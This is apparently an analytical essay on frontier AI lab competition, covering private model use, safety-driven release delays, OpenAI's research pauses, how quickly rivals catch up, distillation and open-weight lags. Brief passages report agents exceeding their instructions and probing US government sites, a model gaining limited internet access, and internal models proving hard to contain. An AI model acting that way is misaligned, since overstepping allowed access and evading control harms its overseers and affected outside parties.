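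A rival that buys coding agents clearly benefits from running them on someone else's chips. OpenAI has to divide its chips between agents, experiments and customers, while ByteDance can pay for agents on Azure and keep its own chips for experiments. This only helps if ByteDance has enough chips to test what the agents write. In November, the US began requiring data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia to get a licence for advanced AI chips, a rule aimed at Chinese firms that rent them. Banks then paused work on a $480 million loan for chips that ByteDance would have used. ByteDance may find it easier to buy another lab's coding agents than to get the computing power to make full use of them.

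### Models held back for safety

A lab's staff may be able to keep using a model that the lab has decided isn't safe to release. This can make the period of private use much longer than testing and marketing alone would. Mythos Preview is the clearest case, because Anthropic restricted it over its cyber capabilities and most outsiders waited at least eight weeks longer for access than the selected partners.

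OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. Persistence is also useful in a research agent, since a model that gives up easily needs more help from people. The persistence that made GPT-6.1 Astra risky to sell may therefore have made it more valuable to OpenAI's researchers.

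OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, but outsiders had to wait until mid-November for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about ten weeks after the original Astra. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much its researchers used GPT-6.1 in the meantime, so we can't tell whether the delay increased its lead.

By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to go further and keep future frontier models for internal use only. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

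The argument for keeping a model internal is that a lab can watch a few thousand employees much more closely than millions of customers. But this could also increase the lab's lead, even with strict limits on what staff can do. In the earlier example, a lab that ran at 1.3 times its rival's speed for six weeks gained 0.45 months. If it instead kept the model private for six months, under rules that halved the extra speed, it would gain 0.9 months.

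Keeping its best models private helps a lab gain on a rival only if the rival has nothing similar. If OpenAI and Anthropic both kept equally good models private, neither would gain on the other. Labs that rely on buying agents could fall further behind the top two, because the best agents would no longer be for sale.

Safety reviews can shorten or lengthen the time a lab has a model to itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The first review delays the lab's head start, while the second prolongs it by delaying release. If the first review takes two weeks and the model comes out six weeks later than it otherwise would have, private use lasts four weeks longer. If OpenAI's reviewers decide that even staff shouldn't use the model, the lab gets no head start from it.

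### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI slowed or stopped parts of its research several times between July and October.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI restored some code execution fairly quickly, the rest case by case |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
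| From 7 August | Work with Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements | A significant number of jobs were still waiting on 18 August |
| By 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |

Most of the August details come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's November account links the September pause to a research model that gained limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported at the time that the pause followed the disclosure of several incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions.

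The two-week pause and the September pause lasted 25 days in total. If all of OpenAI's research had stopped for that long, a rival working at its usual pace would have gained 0.8 months. OpenAI would then have needed 2.7 months at 1.3 times the rival's speed to recover that. In the earlier example of a 4.3-month lead over a rival that copies, 25 days without research would shorten the lead to about 3.2 months.

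The actual loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI continued other research and moved many of the idle chips to other models. But the loss didn't need to be large to cancel the benefit of having Astra first. At 1.3 times a rival's speed, OpenAI would gain 0.3 to 0.45 months from four to six weeks of private use. The pauses would have cancelled that gain if they stopped between a third and just over half of its research.

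The pauses may matter less in the long run than the permanent safeguards that came with them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If half of a lab's experiment compute goes to monitored inference, the lab can run 9% fewer experiments with the same chips. By Greenblatt's formula, its algorithmic progress is then about 4% slower. Over a year, that adds up to a delay of about half a month, as much as a complete two-week stop. The safeguards also make some future pauses more likely. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

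The effect on OpenAI's lead also depends on what its rivals do. Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevent the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In February, it had dropped a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable to control. It reasoned that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

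OpenAI expects to pause again, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. If they all paused for the same length of time, OpenAI wouldn't fall behind. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident labs are in their monitoring. If he is right, a lab that can quickly establish that a new model is safe to use could get more research done with it than a rival whose staff aren't allowed to run their slightly better model.

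## How quickly do rivals catch up with a leader?

Another leading lab usually matches the best public model in a little over three months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take roughly four to seven months. No lab has held first place for much more than seven months since September 2024. These figures all come from release dates, and labs keep models to themselves for varying lengths of time before releasing them, so the real gaps could be larger or smaller.

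### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI's list of models that set a record on its capability index, the ECI, goes up to August 2026. The table adds the three models that have reached the top since then.

| Lab in first place | From | Next lab to reach the top | Months in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | Google DeepMind, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 |
| Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | OpenAI, with o3 | 0.5 |
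| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | Google DeepMind, with Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | OpenAI, with GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.8 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | Anthropic, with Claude Fable 5 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | OpenAI, with GPT-6 Astra | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | Anthropic, with Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | OpenAI, with GPT-6.2 Astra (a rough tie) | About a week |

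OpenAI's stretches in first place look long partly because it kept beating its own records. Thirteen models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and the median time before another lab released a model at least as good was 3.4 months. Rivals took longest to match o3, at 7.1 months, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it in under three months.

A lag this size could come from a real speed advantage. In the earlier example, where a follower copies its leader, a lab working at 1.5 times its rival's pace ended up 2.9 months ahead in calendar time. But two equally fast labs that took turns releasing models would produce much the same record.

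Anthropic seemed to open up a bigger lead on November 9, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*). The model scored 174 on the ECI, against a previous best of 169 for GPT-6 Astra, according to that week's issue of Epoch AI's newsletter. At the earlier trend of 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes about four months. But within about a week, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places both models at the top of the index.

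Anthropic kept a small lead on another index, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Its Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to O'Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second with about 62, judging by the comparisons in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

A five-point lead on the ECI is also hard to measure reliably. The 90% intervals for recent models run about three points either way, equivalent to two and a half months of progress at the earlier trend. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, but the model's score had risen to 169 by November.

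Software engineering scores may be a better guide to research speed than overall scores. Lee found that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked Astra first on their set of 206 tasks from eleven valuable fields but judged it bad at software engineering. Anthropic may therefore have had the better public coding agent for most of the autumn, including the weeks when OpenAI held the top overall score.

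### What release dates hide

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's table of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the ECI sixteen days before that release. OpenAI may have improved o3 during the wait, but it probably had a model of similar quality months earlier. Google's brief lead in the spring of 2025 was in models available to customers.

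GPT-6.2 Astra, released a week after Fable 5.2, is a clearer case. Nobody can train and test a frontier model in a week, so OpenAI must have had Astra, or something close to it, before Fable 5.2 came out. Both labs had been working on their models for months, and outsiders don't know which reached that level of capability first.

The uncertainty is large compared with the gaps people try to measure. Outsiders waited between about 4 and 18 weeks for the recent models whose private-use periods we can estimate. Fable 5.2 was released one week before GPT-6.2 Astra. If Fable 5.2 spent 18 weeks in private use and Astra spent 4, Anthropic's staff had their model 15 weeks before OpenAI's staff had theirs. If the waits were the other way round, OpenAI's staff were 13 weeks ahead.

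Release schedules also make a lab's standing fluctuate. Between releases, a lab that is improving steadily appears to fall a month further behind every month, then seems to recover all of that loss on the day of its next release.

### Google's fall and recovery

Google's position changed more than any other leading lab's between late 2025 and late 2026.

| Date | Google's best public model | ECI score | Compared with the best model from another lab |
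|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 points ahead |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 1.6 points behind |
| 9 June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7.9 points behind |
| 13 August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 points behind |

On 12 August, the day before Gemini 3.7 Flash came out, Google's best score was lower than one OpenAI had reached eight months earlier. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had told hundreds of staff in April to move faster. By August, Google had delayed its new flagship by two months because it still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). 肖 (2026), in *谷歌AI人事动荡*, an article on Google's management troubles, adds that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed planned releases in June and mid-July.

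At the end of September, Gemini 4 Argon drew level with GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 points on that index, five fewer than Fable 5.2 and about two fewer than GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes it as a small gain in intelligence at about 17% lower cost per task. Kan and colleagues thought Neon was a big improvement for Google but still overrated.

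Google can't have done eight months of research in seven weeks, so much of the gap in August must have come from the wait for its next large model. It had released only smaller Flash models since February. Part of the recovery may come from the switch between indices. Still, Google returned to within a few points of the leaders in the same autumn that Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration from AI in its own research. That is good evidence that a lab with enough money and chips can catch up without the best coding agents.

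A leading AI model can fall far behind within about a year. Gemini 3 Pro was the best model in the world by Epoch AI's measure when Google released it. About a year later, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page ranked it 55th of 242. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released the month after Gemini 3 Pro, had fallen from 2nd to 44th.

### How knowledge gets to rivals

A published paper gives rivals a method and some evidence that it works, so they don't have to find it themselves. It rarely includes the training data, the failed attempts or the software that keeps tens of thousands of chips running together. In the best-known recent example, DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and described how it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, so every other lab could start from there. Mertens and colleagues found that, across the field, shared progress and companies' private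 techniques contributed about equally to the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score. Shared progress includes knowledge that spread by any route, so publication accounts for at most about half of that fall.

Labs also learn from each other's products. Outsiders can measure what a model does, how long it takes to respond and what it costs, but they can't see how the lab trained it. Rivals often benefit most from learning that something is possible. OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024, but hid the model's full reasoning and didn't explain its training in detail. DeepSeek and Google both had reasoning models available just over four months later, and Anthropic had one after five and a half months.

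Getting the full benefit took longer. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's progress on the ECI didn't speed up until late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's. Anthropic evidently had the basic idea long before then, but it may have lacked the training tasks, infrastructure or practical skill to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, or it may have used its chips for other things.

A rival can learn more from distillation than from observation, because its model trains directly on the leading model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, that would be 32 billion tokens. This would be small next to the trillions of tokens labs use for pretraining, but a lot for the later stages of training.

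Distillation could help explain how followers catch up using much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. It puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, an estimate it labels speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. General progress in methods would explain some of that difference even if Moonshot had copied nothing.

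A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs doesn't get the teacher's data, code or training recipe, so it may struggle to become much more capable than the teacher. Outsiders also can't distil a model until they have access to it, so the leader's head start lasts at least as long as it keeps the model private. Leaders are now trying to restrict distillation after release too. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June with guardrails against distillation-related queries, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the system can pass flagged queries to an older model.

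People carry knowledge that never gets into a paper, such as which promising ideas failed and which small experiments predict results at scale. On 5 August 2026, Google announced that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving after 27 years. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he founded Discovery Loop with three other senior Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Two of the four had been Gemini's original technical co-leads. 华尔街见闻's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4* describes their exit as part of a series of recent AI staff departures from Google.

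Discovery Loop plans to automate research with a system that proposes hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, and learns from the results. The founders know how Google built Gemini and have worked together for many years, but they had to leave behind Google's code, data and most of its chips.

The four founders' departure is a less clear case of knowledge going to a rival than a move to OpenAI or Anthropic would have been, because Google remains close to their new company. 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026) reports that Google is a founding investor, will supply cloud services and early computing power, and will collaborate on research. 肖 suggests that the departure may hurt Google DeepMind without hurting Google's cloud or investment businesses. Some of what the founders learn could also reach Google.

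Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed 4% lower that day, though investors were also reacting to a change in who ran Google DeepMind. It is too early to tell how much the lab lost. Argon came out less than two months later, so the founders were probably still at Google for most of the work on it. The models Google releases in 2027 will be a better test.

Some useful knowledge doesn't move easily even within one company. 肖 points out that Google Cloud has most of the contact with business customers, while Google DeepMind builds the models and the coding tools. This makes it hard for DeepMind to get reports of where agents fail in real codebases, which 肖 thinks may be one reason Google fell behind in coding. A researcher who left for a rival couldn't take such data along either.

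Theft can give a rival almost any of the leader's advantages, depending on what the thief takes. Stolen weights give a rival a working model immediately, if it has the chips to run it, but not the means to build the next one. Stolen code and training recipes would speed up its research more. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Files like these could help a rival build infrastructure, which is otherwise slow to copy. Theft is probably more common than known cases suggest, because a lab may never notice that it happened.

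Finally, rivals may discover the same thing independently. Labs read the same papers, hire from the same universities and use similar chips, so they often try similar ideas at about the same time. The near tie in November is easier to explain this way than by copying. Google and DeepSeek may also have been working on reasoning models before they saw o1. Independent discovery is the hardest route for a leader to block, because secrecy doesn't prevent it.

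### Open-weight and Chinese models

Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese labs, so people often use them to judge how far behind China is. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That was slightly more than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Later estimates vary depending on the test used.

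| Comparison with closed models | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models on the ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 on the ECI | June 2026 | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 on the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Open-weight models on a furniture-assembly test | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 on cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

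The last two figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the 3.4-month lag for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. Its lag on the ECI is twice as long, so a three-month difference between two published estimates doesn't necessarily mean that anything has changed.

All these lags measure how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score, which can make the open model look closer than it is. Suppose a closed lab releases a model scoring 150 in January and another scoring 158 in May. An open model released in June with a score of 151 is seven points behind, but its lag is only one month because no closed model had reached 151 before May. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, which would take almost seven months to close at 14 points a year. yaroslavvb gives a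 similar warning about GLM-5.2, which had 51 points when Claude Fable 5 had 60.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). On the ECI, however, it was almost four points behind Sol and five behind Fable 5.

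*How far behind are open models?* compares eight private benchmarks with nine public ones. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, probably because developers tune their models to public tests. Distillation could have a similar effect if a student model copies its teacher's answers to common kinds of question but does worse on unfamiliar ones. Open-weight models that appear to be 4 months behind on a public index could therefore actually be 8 months behind.

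### Could the real leads be growing in private?

The gaps between labs' released models may well understate the gaps between their private ones. Labs publish less than they used to. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. If rivals match a new model in three or four months, a paper delayed by six comes too late to help them. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment kept other labs from learning what had sped up Anthropic's research. Labs may also hold back their best models. By November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had much stronger models in private than they had released.

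If the leader stopped releasing its best models, its lead could grow for years and no public index would show it. Secrecy would also slow copying, since rivals can't study, buy or distil a model they can't use.

The public record shows no sign yet of one lab pulling far ahead. Rivals took 1.5 months to match GPT-5.5 Pro, 2.8 months to match Fable 5, 2.2 months to match GPT-6 Astra and about a week to match Fable 5.2, all less than the median of 3.4 months. If one lab were pulling far ahead in private, we might expect it to occasionally release a model that took rivals much longer to match.

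That argument isn't conclusive, because a leader could release a model just good enough to keep its customers and save a better one for its own researchers. But it would then risk losing those customers whenever a rival released something better. Secrecy also does little to stop rivals from making the same discoveries independently, and it can only partly stop departing staff from sharing what they know.

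Secrecy at the leading labs probably matters more for labs outside the top three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the staff and compute to discover most things for themselves. A lab that relies on papers, open models and distillation has much less to work with when the leaders stop publishing and restrict their products. The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones has widened slightly since October 2025, which is consistent with this, although a change that small could have other causes.

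### What happened with memory chips

Economists have measured how firms learn from each other in an older industry. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly data on the makers of seven generations of DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, from 1974 to 1992. They found that a firm's costs fell by about 20% each time its experience doubled. They also found that a firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more. A simple version of the relationship is

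cost = k × (own output + ⅓ × rivals' output)^(−0.32)

where k is a constant and output means all the chips of that generation made so far. The exponent of −0.32 produces the 20% fall.

A firm learns a lot from its rivals in total, because together they make most of the chips. Suppose one firm has made 20% of the world's chips and another has made 10%, and a rival's chip adds a third as much experience as a firm's own. The larger firm's experience is then 20 + 80/3, or 46.7, and the smaller firm's is 10 + 90/3, or 40. The smaller firm's costs are only 5% higher than the larger firm's, but would be 25% higher if firms learned nothing from each other.

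Irwin and Klenow also found that chip firms learned as much from rivals abroad as from rivals at home. Similarly, Chinese AI labs have stayed within months of American ones. Experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next, with a statistically significant effect in only two of the seven generations, so a firm that led in one generation had to earn its lead again in the next. In AI, first place on the ECI has likewise changed hands seven times since September 2024.

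Leads may last longer in AI than they did in DRAM memory chips. A coding agent helps to design its successor, unlike a memory chip, so experience may carry over much more strongly from one generation to the next. But copying is also easier in AI, because a lab can use a rival's model to produce training data for its own, whereas owning a rival's memory chip reveals little about how to make it cheaply.

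The estimate that firms learn a third as much from a rival's chip as from one of their own doesn't apply to AI labs either. It describes factories that made nearly identical products and improved by making more of them. Labs improve mostly through research, so the closest equivalent of output would be the experiments they have run. To repeat the study for AI, economists would need to know how many experiments each lab ran and how much its methods improved as a result.
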